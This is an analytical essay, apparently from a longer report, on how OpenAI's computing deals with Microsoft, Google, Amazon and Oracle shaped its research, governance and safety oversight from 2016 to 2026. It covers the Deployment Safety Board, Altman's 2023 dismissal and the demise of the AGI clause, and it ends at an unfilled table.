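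This makes the outlook for universities somewhat better than Sutskever suggested. After the match, OpenAI trained a second model, called Rerun, from scratch in two months. Berner and colleagues estimate that a setup an eighth of the size would have needed at least five months. The smaller setup would have used about 64 optimizer GPUs, a similar number for choosing actions, and the CPUs to run the games. At Azure's 2016 list price, and with OpenAI's split of costs, five months would have cost a little under $1 million. That is a lot for a university group, but some could raise it. They could not have afforded the years of trial and error that preceded Rerun, and five months is much longer than Sutskever's window of 7 to 10 days.

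The 95% figure looks too high. Rerun used about a fifth as much optimizer computing as OpenAI Five and beat it in more than 98% of games, because by then OpenAI knew which model and settings to use. Some of that knowledge came from small experiments, which showed, for instance, that using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that data only a few minutes old slowed it significantly. Without findings like these, OpenAI would have wasted much of a bigger cluster's extra capacity. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that OpenAI was "bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas", which is hard to reconcile with his June claim that running many experiments mattered so little.

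### Why OpenAI could leave but could not get Microsoft to pay

Switching providers was fairly easy in 2017 and 2018. The 2016 agreement let either side leave at any time, and OpenAI had written versions of its training software for both Azure and Google Cloud. The experiment also did not need an unusually fast network. In June 2018, the optimizers had only 58 megabytes of gradients to average per update and could do most of the averaging while computing. The machines running games far outnumbered the optimizers but needed no fast links to one another. OpenAI thanked staff at both Google Cloud and Azure in its paper, so it may well have used both.

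OpenAI's ability to leave did not give it enough leverage to get what it wanted from Microsoft. In 2016, Microsoft had considered OpenAI's reputation worth a projected loss of $15 million. By early 2018, its executives feared losing OpenAI to Amazon but were still reluctant to spend another $35 million to $50 million to keep it. OpenAI's best protection was that another large provider would take its business, but that provider turned out to be Google, the company it most wanted to beat. Altman's first email to Musk about an AI lab, reproduced in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, said it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build advanced AI first.

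The same freedom would have made it hard for a provider to stop an experiment on safety grounds unless its competitors shared its concerns. Microsoft refused to fund the Dota 2 experiment, and it went ahead on another company's machines. Microsoft was not refusing for safety reasons, however, and a Dota bot posed little danger.

It would also have needed to know more about OpenAI's research than Microsoft did. In January 2018, Nadella could not tell what OpenAI was researching. In April, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that the Dota bot's rapid improvement was making some people at the lab worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

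### From computing bills to a for-profit

In his July 2017 email, Sutskever also called funding the biggest thing outside OpenAI's direct control. He thought AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion of hardware, with spending rising exponentially each year. Musk was donating about $20 million a year, and the move to 5,000 GPUs alone could have used up nearly all of it.

The next day, Brockman and Musk discussed merging OpenAI with Cerebras, a chip startup whose hardware Sutskever wanted exclusively for OpenAI. According to Brockman's notes, Musk said during the conversation that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On July 21, Brockman proposed a for-profit that would combine AI research and hardware, starting in 2018. On the night of the August win, Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called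 the victory "the triggering event".

OpenAI already had the idea of a for-profit before Microsoft turned down the $300 million request. The refusal showed that OpenAI could not count on discounts to cover experiments of this size. Negotiations with Musk broke down that fall. By OpenAI's account, he had demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the position of chief executive.

Computing was probably not the only motive. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers highlighted a 2017 diary entry in which Brockman seemed keen on "making money for us", TechCentral.ie reported. Sutskever testified, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer", according to Courthouse News. That argument suited OpenAI's defense, but he had made much the same case in emails in 2017, years before anyone sued.

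Microsoft's executives learned of OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018. Scott wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew, since he could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort to turn it into a closed, for-profit one. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm a year later, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in July 2019. By then Scott had changed his mind about the research, and in an email published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails he called his dismissal of game-playing AI "a mistake". He had started to take the work more seriously when the labs used the infrastructure they had built to make language models that Microsoft could not easily replicate.

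## Microsoft's exclusive agreement with OpenAI, 2019 to 2023

In March 2019, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under its nonprofit. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. Four months later Microsoft, which had refused to subsidize the Dota 2 project, agreed to invest $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

### What $1 billion bought

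Fear of Google did much to persuade Microsoft's executives to invest in OpenAI. In June 2019, Kevin Scott told Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates that he "got very, very worried" when he compared Google's ability to train models with Microsoft's, GeekWire reported. Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead. Nadella later testified that he and Scott had driven the decision because OpenAI's work on large language models looked more promising than the alternatives. Scott told the jury in 2026 that he had proposed the investment to keep Microsoft competitive, despite his early doubts about whether OpenAI's donors had agreed to a for-profit partnership (Atkins, *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told*, 2026).

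Microsoft (2019) announced that it and OpenAI would jointly build supercomputing technology in Azure. OpenAI would move its services there, and Microsoft would become its "preferred partner" for commercializing new AI. Microsoft also got a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and an option to invest a second billion dollars.

The exclusivity mostly restricted OpenAI. Microsoft could still work with other developers, and by 2023 it was hosting Llama 2, a model from OpenAI's competitor Meta. OpenAI gave up the freedom to change cloud providers, which had let it leave Amazon in 2016 and take the Dota 2 project to Google. In return, Microsoft was willing to pay for machines on a scale it had turned down a year and a half earlier.

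In an email that July, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the profit cap was larger than 90% of public companies and therefore not "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to make most of its money from Azure anyway. The cap applied only to the return on Microsoft's investment, not to the fees it collected as exclusive provider of the computing for OpenAI's experiments.

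### How Microsoft could veto decisions without a board seat

OpenAI's new company was a limited partnership, in which limited partners supply money and a general partner runs the business. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the general partner, so the nonprofit's board still chose the chief executive and decided what to research and release. Microsoft was a limited partner with no seat on that board.

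An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 shows that Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed more than half of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so none could pass without its approval.

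If the full $1 billion counted toward Microsoft's share, the other partners had together invested about $176 million, roughly $824 million less than Microsoft.

The veto let Microsoft block certain changes but not order any. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who worked on the deals, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI. In written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Altman stated that Microsoft "has no board seat and does not control OpenAI", and that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI. Both statements are compatible with the fact that OpenAI could not change its structure without Microsoft's consent. This veto was powerful because a lab whose experiments keep getting more expensive will eventually need new investors and perhaps a new structure. Wetter confirmed in a deposition that the approval rights covered the restructuring OpenAI carried out in 2025.

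The veto also affected a safety commitment in OpenAI's charter, the "merge and assist" clause, under which OpenAI would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely and would help it instead. Dario Amodei, a senior researcher who later co-founded Anthropic, had made this his top safety demand during the negotiations. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI could still have stopped its own experiments, but it could not have merged with a safer rival unless Microsoft, its largest investor, agreed to let a competitor have the technology Microsoft had paid for.

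Microsoft's one other link to OpenAI's board was Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist. He was a director of both companies from March 2019 until February 2023, according to Musk's complaint as summarized in *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an online digest of the court record. The complaint alleges that this helped the companies coordinate, but a shared director does not prove that Microsoft directed OpenAI.

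### The supercomputer and GPT-3

Microsoft announced OpenAI's supercomputer in May 2020 and compared it with the five fastest publicly ranked supercomputers in the world. It had more than 285,000 CPU cores and 10,000 GPUs, while OpenAI Five had used at most 1,536 GPUs to update its model. Each GPU server had a network connection of 400 gigabits per second, several times faster than the network links of 2016.

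That spring OpenAI also published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, which it had trained on part of a Microsoft cluster. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 350 gigabytes. An Nvidia V100, the chip OpenAI used, holds at most 32 gigabytes, so storing the model alone took at least 11 chips. Training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, nearly five times as many as OpenAI Five's optimizers had performed by its biggest match.

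The new machine's 10,000 V100 chips, working together, could finish a training run the size of GPT-3's in about 10 days, close to the limit Sutskever had set in 2017 for a useful experiment. A university with 64 such chips would need more than four years. These rough estimates assume that training uses 30% of a V100's peak speed, which is about 125 trillion operations per second for this kind of work.

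In September 2020, Microsoft took an exclusive license to GPT-3. Other developers and researchers could still pay to send text to the model and get its answers, but only Microsoft could use the underlying model. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights for anyone to download and study. The partnership let OpenAI's researchers run much larger experiments, but outsiders lost some of their ability to examine the results. The contract was probably not the only cause of this loss, since safety concerns and the need for revenue were also reasons to keep a model private.

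Musk tweeted that the license seemed like "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The following month, Microsoft executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" the lab, and Nadella told them to consider Musk's point of view.

### The 2021 and 2023 investments

Microsoft invested again in March 2021 and January 2023. Each time, the companies also signed an agreement on exclusive cloud computing, commercial rights to OpenAI's technology and the construction of supercomputers. The digest of the court record gives these terms:

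| Date | Investment | Cap on Microsoft's return | Cap as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 |

The three caps add up to $92 billion, a figure that also appears in a January 2023 memo from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to its board. This was probably the most Microsoft could receive, since it matches the caps exactly, though The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become 'the next IBM.'* describes it as a projected return. After five annual increases, the cap on the 2023 investment alone would be about $149 billion.

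OpenAI negotiated the 2021 deal from a weak position. Altman told Microsoft that he was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make the company "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The public did not learn about this investment until January 2023.

In 2022, OpenAI's most frequently cited internal goal was $100 million in revenue, according to notes made that year by Mira Murati, then a vice president. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott considered the target necessary to justify Microsoft's next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. Murati confirmed in her deposition that Altman had described the target to her as important for continued funding from Microsoft. The evidence for what Microsoft demanded is therefore secondhand, and Altman may have had his own reasons to motivate staff. But OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing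 team and its business for large companies.

Microsoft was becoming dependent too. In an internal email from April 2022, Nadella worried that OpenAI would become the dominant company and leave Microsoft as "the next IBM", according to The Next Web. In the 1980s, IBM built the personal computer but left the operating system to Microsoft, which ended up with the more valuable business.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. By early 2023 it had 6 million daily users, as many as the available machines could serve, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Altman told Nadella that the only real reason to rush out a paid version was that OpenAI was "so out of capacity". OpenAI could not rent more computers from Amazon or Google.

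Outsiders disagreed with Altman about what the 2023 deal meant. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents on the terms, concluded that OpenAI would effectively hand over control until it had repaid Microsoft's money and more. That overstates Microsoft's formal power, because the nonprofit board still ran OpenAI and could fire its chief executive. But the arrangement paid off financially for Microsoft well before any cap mattered. Quartz reported from the 2026 trial that Wetter put total revenue from the relationship at about $9.5 billion. Some of that was probably Microsoft's own investment, which OpenAI had spent on Microsoft's cloud services.

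### The Deployment Safety Board

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. It is the clearest case of a cloud provider having a formal role in a lab's safety decisions. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described the process:

1. The companies agree on capability thresholds. A model that crosses one needs a review before its first release or before someone deploys it in a product.
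2. Staff write up the risks they have found, how they measured them and what they have done about them. They may include results from adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and from outside evaluators.
3. The board reviews this material and examines what the model can do.
4. Microsoft separately reviews its own products that use the model, where it can add further safeguards.

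Microsoft did not name the board's members, say how many came from each company or explain what happened if they disagreed. It described a review rather than a veto, although later accounts treat the board's approval as required before people could use a model. Some trial witnesses and reporters call it OpenAI's own safety board, which leaves it unclear how much power Microsoft had.

The board could at most hold back a release. The thresholds did not require a review before OpenAI started a training run or tested a model internally, so a dangerous experiment could be completed without one. Microsoft wrote that it worked closely with OpenAI while new models were in development on Azure, so its staff may have learned about some risks earlier.

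In 2022, before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India. The safety board had not yet approved it. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened and changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Microsoft's 2023 paper cited GPT-4 as a model that had gone through the board's process, but its description of the board did not mention India. The letter and the paper can both be accurate if the review took place after the Indian test and before the public launch.

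Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, raised the incident at the 2026 trial. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk but said the company needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She did not withdraw this when OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, but she agreed that OpenAI probably needed significant funding to build AGI and that, in her "speculative opinion", it handled safety better than Musk's company xAI.

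The other dispute took place inside OpenAI. Murati, its chief technology officer at the time, testified that Altman told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She said this was untrue, Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. After speaking to Altman, she had checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, and his account did not match Altman's. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reported that The New Yorker had identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023.

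Murati's testimony is evidence that Altman misinformed her about the review, but it does not establish that the model was released without one. She also described her criticism of him as "completely management related". Responding to the lawsuit as a whole, OpenAI said Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor. The Next Web's trial report describes GPT-4 Turbo and the Indian test as one incident, but the other accounts date the test to 2022, the year before GPT-4 Turbo existed.

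The Indian test is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes that cloud providers will check on labs. Microsoft was supposed to be the outside party that slowed a risky release, but it wanted the model for its search engine and ran the test without approval. An OpenAI executive noticed the problem with GPT-4 Turbo because she called a colleague. Microsoft did not use its control of the machines to hold back a model in either case.

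### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to be the stronger check, since it could fire the chief executive, but it often lacked the information to do its job. Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out about ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media. Altman said the board had been discussing a chat product for months but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the board about this release.

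On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and the entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss him. Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley told the jury that the board's worries included Altman's claim about legal clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. The failure to follow the safety board's process was therefore one of the reasons for the dismissal.

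The directors had told Murati the night before that she would be interim chief executive. She called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman got the news, so Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had almost no warning. By that night, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, its head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and several other researchers had resigned. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would leave too.

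Nadella texted Altman early on Saturday that he had an idea. That evening he forwarded a message from Smith, whose lawyers were ready to file the papers for a new subsidiary when the state office opened on Monday. It was called Microsoft RAI Inc., with RAI short for "Responsible Artificial Intelligence". Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, including enough to match the pay and unvested equity that employees would give up by leaving.

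By Sunday the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later testified that this was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been the staff joining Microsoft's competitors. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

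On Tuesday, Altman and Microsoft's executives discussed who should sit on a new board. When Altman proposed one person, whose name is not in the published texts, Nadella answered "No." Scott gave another candidate a "strong strong no". The executives also suggested candidates, and Smith commented on candidates' temperament and judgment. Altman then proposed D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Smith thought it "too risky" to let Summers decide Altman's future, but Altman said he would accept it and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers' phone number.

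OpenAI announced Altman's return that night, with those three as directors. Microsoft later got a nonvoting observer role, according to headlines collected by the writer Gwern. An outside investigation into the events behind the dismissal ended without a written report, according to Tech Brew.

### Whether Microsoft saved OpenAI or defeated its board

Murati provides the best evidence that Microsoft steadied a failing organization. She had criticized Altman's honesty, and the board had made her interim chief executive in his place. She still supported his return because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. The timing also counts in Microsoft's favor, because senior researchers started resigning on Friday night, before Microsoft had a subsidiary to offer them. The board had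 given Murati less than a day to prepare, and it never made clear to Nadella why it had acted.

But some of the danger came from Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff. People who quit a startup normally lose their unvested equity and may have to abandon their work. Microsoft was prepared to match the equity, and it already had the supercomputers and a license to OpenAI's technology. A rival could have hired the same people but could not easily have given them the same models and machines. Because of Microsoft's offer, nearly all of OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave with little to lose personally.

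The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not keep him out. Staff turned against the board so quickly that it might have lost even if Microsoft had stayed neutral. But Microsoft made his return much more likely by helping to keep the staff together, and its executives also screened the people who would oversee him. Summers joined the board despite Smith's objection. Still, Altman was helping choose the directors who would examine his own conduct, with advice from an investor that stood to lose billions if they decided against him.

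Microsoft probably stopped OpenAI from collapsing, and in doing so defeated the board's oversight. Nadella may well not have wanted to weaken the nonprofit, but his company needed OpenAI's researchers to keep producing models, which gave it a strong reason to side with the person they would follow. The directors' formal powers did not protect them against a partner that could hire the lab's staff and run their experiments without the lab.

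### The claim against Microsoft in court

Musk argued that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by becoming a commercial business and that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach. An expert for his side calculated that Microsoft should give up between $13.3 billion and $25.1 billion of its gains.

In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the aiding-and-abetting claim to trial. She found "considerable evidence" from which a jury might conclude that Microsoft knew of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The evidence included Scott's 2018 email about OpenAI's donors. She dismissed a claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself, because Musk had no contract or similar relationship with the company. She also dismissed a claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract, as MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft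 fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026) also reported.

Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that the investments broke any special commitments. He said he was "very proud" that Microsoft had backed the lab when nobody else would (Luciano-Adams, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, 2026).

After a trial of about three weeks, the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the claim that OpenAI had broken a trust, according to a press report quoted in *Can They Both Lose* (Atrios, 2026). The jury's verdict was advisory, and the judge accepted it the same day. Microsoft welcomed the decision to dismiss the claims "as untimely" and said it remained committed to working with OpenAI, according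 to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a trust or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped.

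## How OpenAI's exclusive tie to Microsoft ended, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, OpenAI announced plans to replace its capped-profit structure, but it needed Microsoft's consent to do so. It also wanted to buy computing from other suppliers. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the two companies changed their terms three times, and each time Microsoft gave up some control over where OpenAI could buy computing or sell its models.

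| Date | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Freedom to get new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it | A large new Azure commitment of undisclosed size |
| October 2025 | Consent to its restructuring, and freedom to buy capacity from anyone | About 27% of the new company, $250 billion of further Azure purchases, and rights to OpenAI's models through 2032 |
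| April 2026 | Freedom to sell all its products on any cloud, and a cap on the revenue it shares with Microsoft | An end to its own revenue-share payments, and payments from OpenAI through 2030 whether or not it reaches AGI |

### The right of first refusal

In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could now get new capacity elsewhere, but only if Microsoft declined to supply it. GeekWire reported that the change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data-center project that OpenAI announced at the White House the same day. Its partners included the cloud provider Oracle and the investment company SoftBank.

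Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". But Microsoft remained the only company that could host OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software sends requests to the models. Letting go of the experiments rather than the sales made commercial sense for Microsoft, but it meant OpenAI could run its largest experiments on machines that Microsoft did not control. Microsoft would presumably still hear about a big new cluster before another company supplied it, because OpenAI had to ask Microsoft first, but it lost that advantage nine months later.

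### What OpenAI paid to restructure

OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Court documents reviewed by GeekWire show that an investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the change by the end of 2025. Microsoft could therefore delay both the restructuring and the investment by withholding its approval.

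The two sides had to agree on how much of the new company Microsoft would own. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation presumably suited Microsoft, since its capped claim on profits would convert into a larger share of a less valuable company. Microsoft and OpenAI settled on 32.5%, which fell to about 27% after new investors bought in. At OpenAI's market valuation of $500 billion, the stake was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times what Microsoft had invested. The nonprofit also became a minority shareholder.

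In the October agreement, OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI could now release open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, if they met certain capability criteria. Such releases could restore some of the access outside researchers lost when OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft alone.

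The agreement also allowed Microsoft to try to build AGI without OpenAI. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which limited the size of Microsoft's experiments but not OpenAI's. The thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they probably did not restrict anything Microsoft was about to do. They look more like protection against a competitor than a safety measure.

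### Amazon's return

Six days after closing the Microsoft deal, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already arranged that summer to run services on the cloud of Google, the rival it was founded to counter.

In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI said it would buy 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon would also be the only outside cloud provider to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. Like Microsoft's 2019 deal, Amazon's combined an investment with cloud sales and a role in selling OpenAI's products, but this time OpenAI could keep its other suppliers.

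Microsoft and OpenAI responded the same day with a joint statement that nothing in their relationship had changed. Microsoft still had the exclusive right to host stateless access to OpenAI's models, in which the API handles each request separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Even stateless requests that resulted from the Amazon partnership would therefore run on Azure. Frontier would stay on Azure too, so Amazon could sell an OpenAI product that ran on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft would also receive a share of OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers, including Amazon.

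This arrangement lasted two months. Foley writes that Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could serve all its products through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's license, which still ran through 2032, was no longer exclusive. New products would still launch on Azure first unless Microsoft could not support them and chose not to. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that, in exchange for losing its exclusivity, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from the OpenAI products it resold.

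Microsoft may not have lost out. David Berry, an analyst at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, pointed out that Microsoft could now offer the best models from any lab, while OpenAI would have to keep making the best models to attract cloud providers. By then Microsoft was also working with Anthropic.

### The AGI clause

The April announcement also ended an unusual term, in the partnership since 2019, that excluded AGI from Microsoft's commercial rights. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested, its money was meant to pay for the research, and OpenAI wrote that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs.

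The clause was meant to end Microsoft's rights to future models once OpenAI's board decided that the lab had reached AGI. The nonprofit could then share AGI, sell it or hold it back without satisfying its largest investor. This addressed a real danger, since a company that has spent billions on a technology will usually want to sell it.

But the charter's definition is too vague to settle a dispute worth billions of dollars. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison traces how the wording changed. According to a December 2024 report by The Information that he quotes, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

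That figure is close to the $92 billion total of the caps on Microsoft's returns. Microsoft would therefore lose its rights only when OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay Microsoft nearly all the returns it was entitled to. This threshold protected Microsoft's investment well but had little to do with safety. A model could do most people's jobs, or help attackers break into power stations, without being able to earn $100 billion.

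It is unclear how the financial test fitted with the board's power to decide. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could determine when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI had considered an early declaration based on a coding agent, a program that writes software with little supervision. OpenAI never made one, and the claims may be wrong. But the possibility of a declaration gave OpenAI something to bargain with while it needed Microsoft's approval for the restructuring.

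In October 2025, OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies did not describe. This removed most of the clause's purpose, because Microsoft would keep access to technology that the 2019 deal had excluded. The terms that still depended on AGI were mostly commercial: the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusivity and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

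The joint statement in February 2026 confirmed that the definition and the process were unchanged. In April, the companies agreed that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, with a cap on the total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the news site The Verge took this to mean that the clause was no longer in effect.

#### Whether it was ever a safety check

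The clause was arguably more than a bargaining chip. In its original form, it would have let OpenAI's nonprofit withhold the most powerful models from Microsoft, which had strong reasons to sell them. The board would have needed to prove only that a model was AGI, not that it was dangerous. Even unused, the clause might have made investors take the nonprofit's mission more seriously.

But the clause could not have stopped a dangerous experiment, because it put no limits on training or internal testing. It took effect only after OpenAI had built AGI, and it changed who could use the result. For its first six years, it relied on OpenAI's own judgment, which was not neutral because OpenAI stood to gain financially from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose. The board's formal powers had also failed in 2023, when Microsoft and the staff opposed it. On balance, the clause worked mainly as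 a bargaining chip, and OpenAI traded it away in stages for shares, money and freedom to do business elsewhere.

Now that the AGI clause has been removed, OpenAI can say whether a model is AGI without changing what it owes Microsoft, so its statements on the subject may be more trustworthy. The drawback is that no announced term would take a very advanced model away from Microsoft before 2032.

The companies did not mention the expert panel in April, so its future is also uncertain. It could have given outsiders a contractual reason to examine OpenAI's most capable systems. Under the October terms, its verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI could also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods and to models meant only for internal use. Those rights may let Microsoft see experiments that the public never hears about, and it is strange, from a safety standpoint, that the agreement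 would have ended this access just as OpenAI reached AGI.

### Who depends on whom

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. In the next quarter it recorded $10 billion, two thirds more than the previous year's quarterly average. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue for the quarter and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising, as Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from the company's filing.

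OpenAI makes up a larger share of Microsoft's cloud and AI businesses. Azure's revenue that quarter was $33.2 billion, up 48% from a year earlier (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). OpenAI's $10 billion would be 30% of that if all of it were for Azure, though some is probably revenue share. OpenAI accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, according to an analysis of Microsoft's filings (reported in Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*).

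Microsoft has yet to receive much of the income it expects from OpenAI. At the end of June, OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion, or about three months of Microsoft's revenue from the lab at the year's average rate. In early 2026, Microsoft had a backlog of $625 billion in signed but undelivered orders, and OpenAI accounted for 45% of it, or about $281 billion. Revenue also overstates what Microsoft gains, because it has to pay for the chips and buildings. Microsoft does not publish its profit margin on OpenAI's business.

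OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft. "Three years ago, we relied on a single compute provider," its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026. Its largest known contract is now with Oracle, for $300 billion of computing over five years, according to Ewan Scott's *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (2026). With the $250 billion for Azure and the original $38 billion for Amazon, the total is $588 billion, of which Microsoft's share is about 43%. This is only a rough measure because the contracts cover different periods and the total leaves out Google.

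Ending the relationship now would hurt both companies, but OpenAI still looks more exposed. If Microsoft left, OpenAI would probably be short of machines for a long time, since its other suppliers are still building capacity, though it could keep training models, which it could not have done in 2023. Microsoft would lose its biggest AI customer but keep its shares in OpenAI, nearly 90% of its revenue, and data centers it could rent to others.

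OpenAI has also taken on new risks. The Oracle contract averages $60 billion a year, while GeekWire put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at a little over $20 billion. Oracle has had to raise large sums to build what it promised. Dina (2026), in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*, reported that in November 2026 Oracle insisted the contract was fully funded after it raised $20 billion, and called any future reports to the contrary "incorrect and wrong". OpenAI's plans now depend partly on whether investors believe Oracle, which has an obvious interest in reassuring them.

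### Who owns the machines

OpenAI trained one of its recent flagship models on Oracle's computers. Oracle said in a November 2026 statement that its campus in Abilene, Texas, was "where Astra-6 was trained", apparently referring to GPT-6 Astra. The developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

Abilene is one of the largest AI data centers in the world. By November 1, all eight buildings were probably operating, with computing power equal to about a million Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI bases such estimates on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings, and puts the cost at $31.2 billion. If Abilene's chips could all work on one job at 30% of their peak speed, they could repeat GPT-3's training in less than 20 minutes, compared with about 10 days for Microsoft's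 2020 supercomputer.

OpenAI's other large sites have a mixture of builders and owners. The table combines Epoch AI's research with announcements from the companies.

| Site | Builder | Chip owner | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
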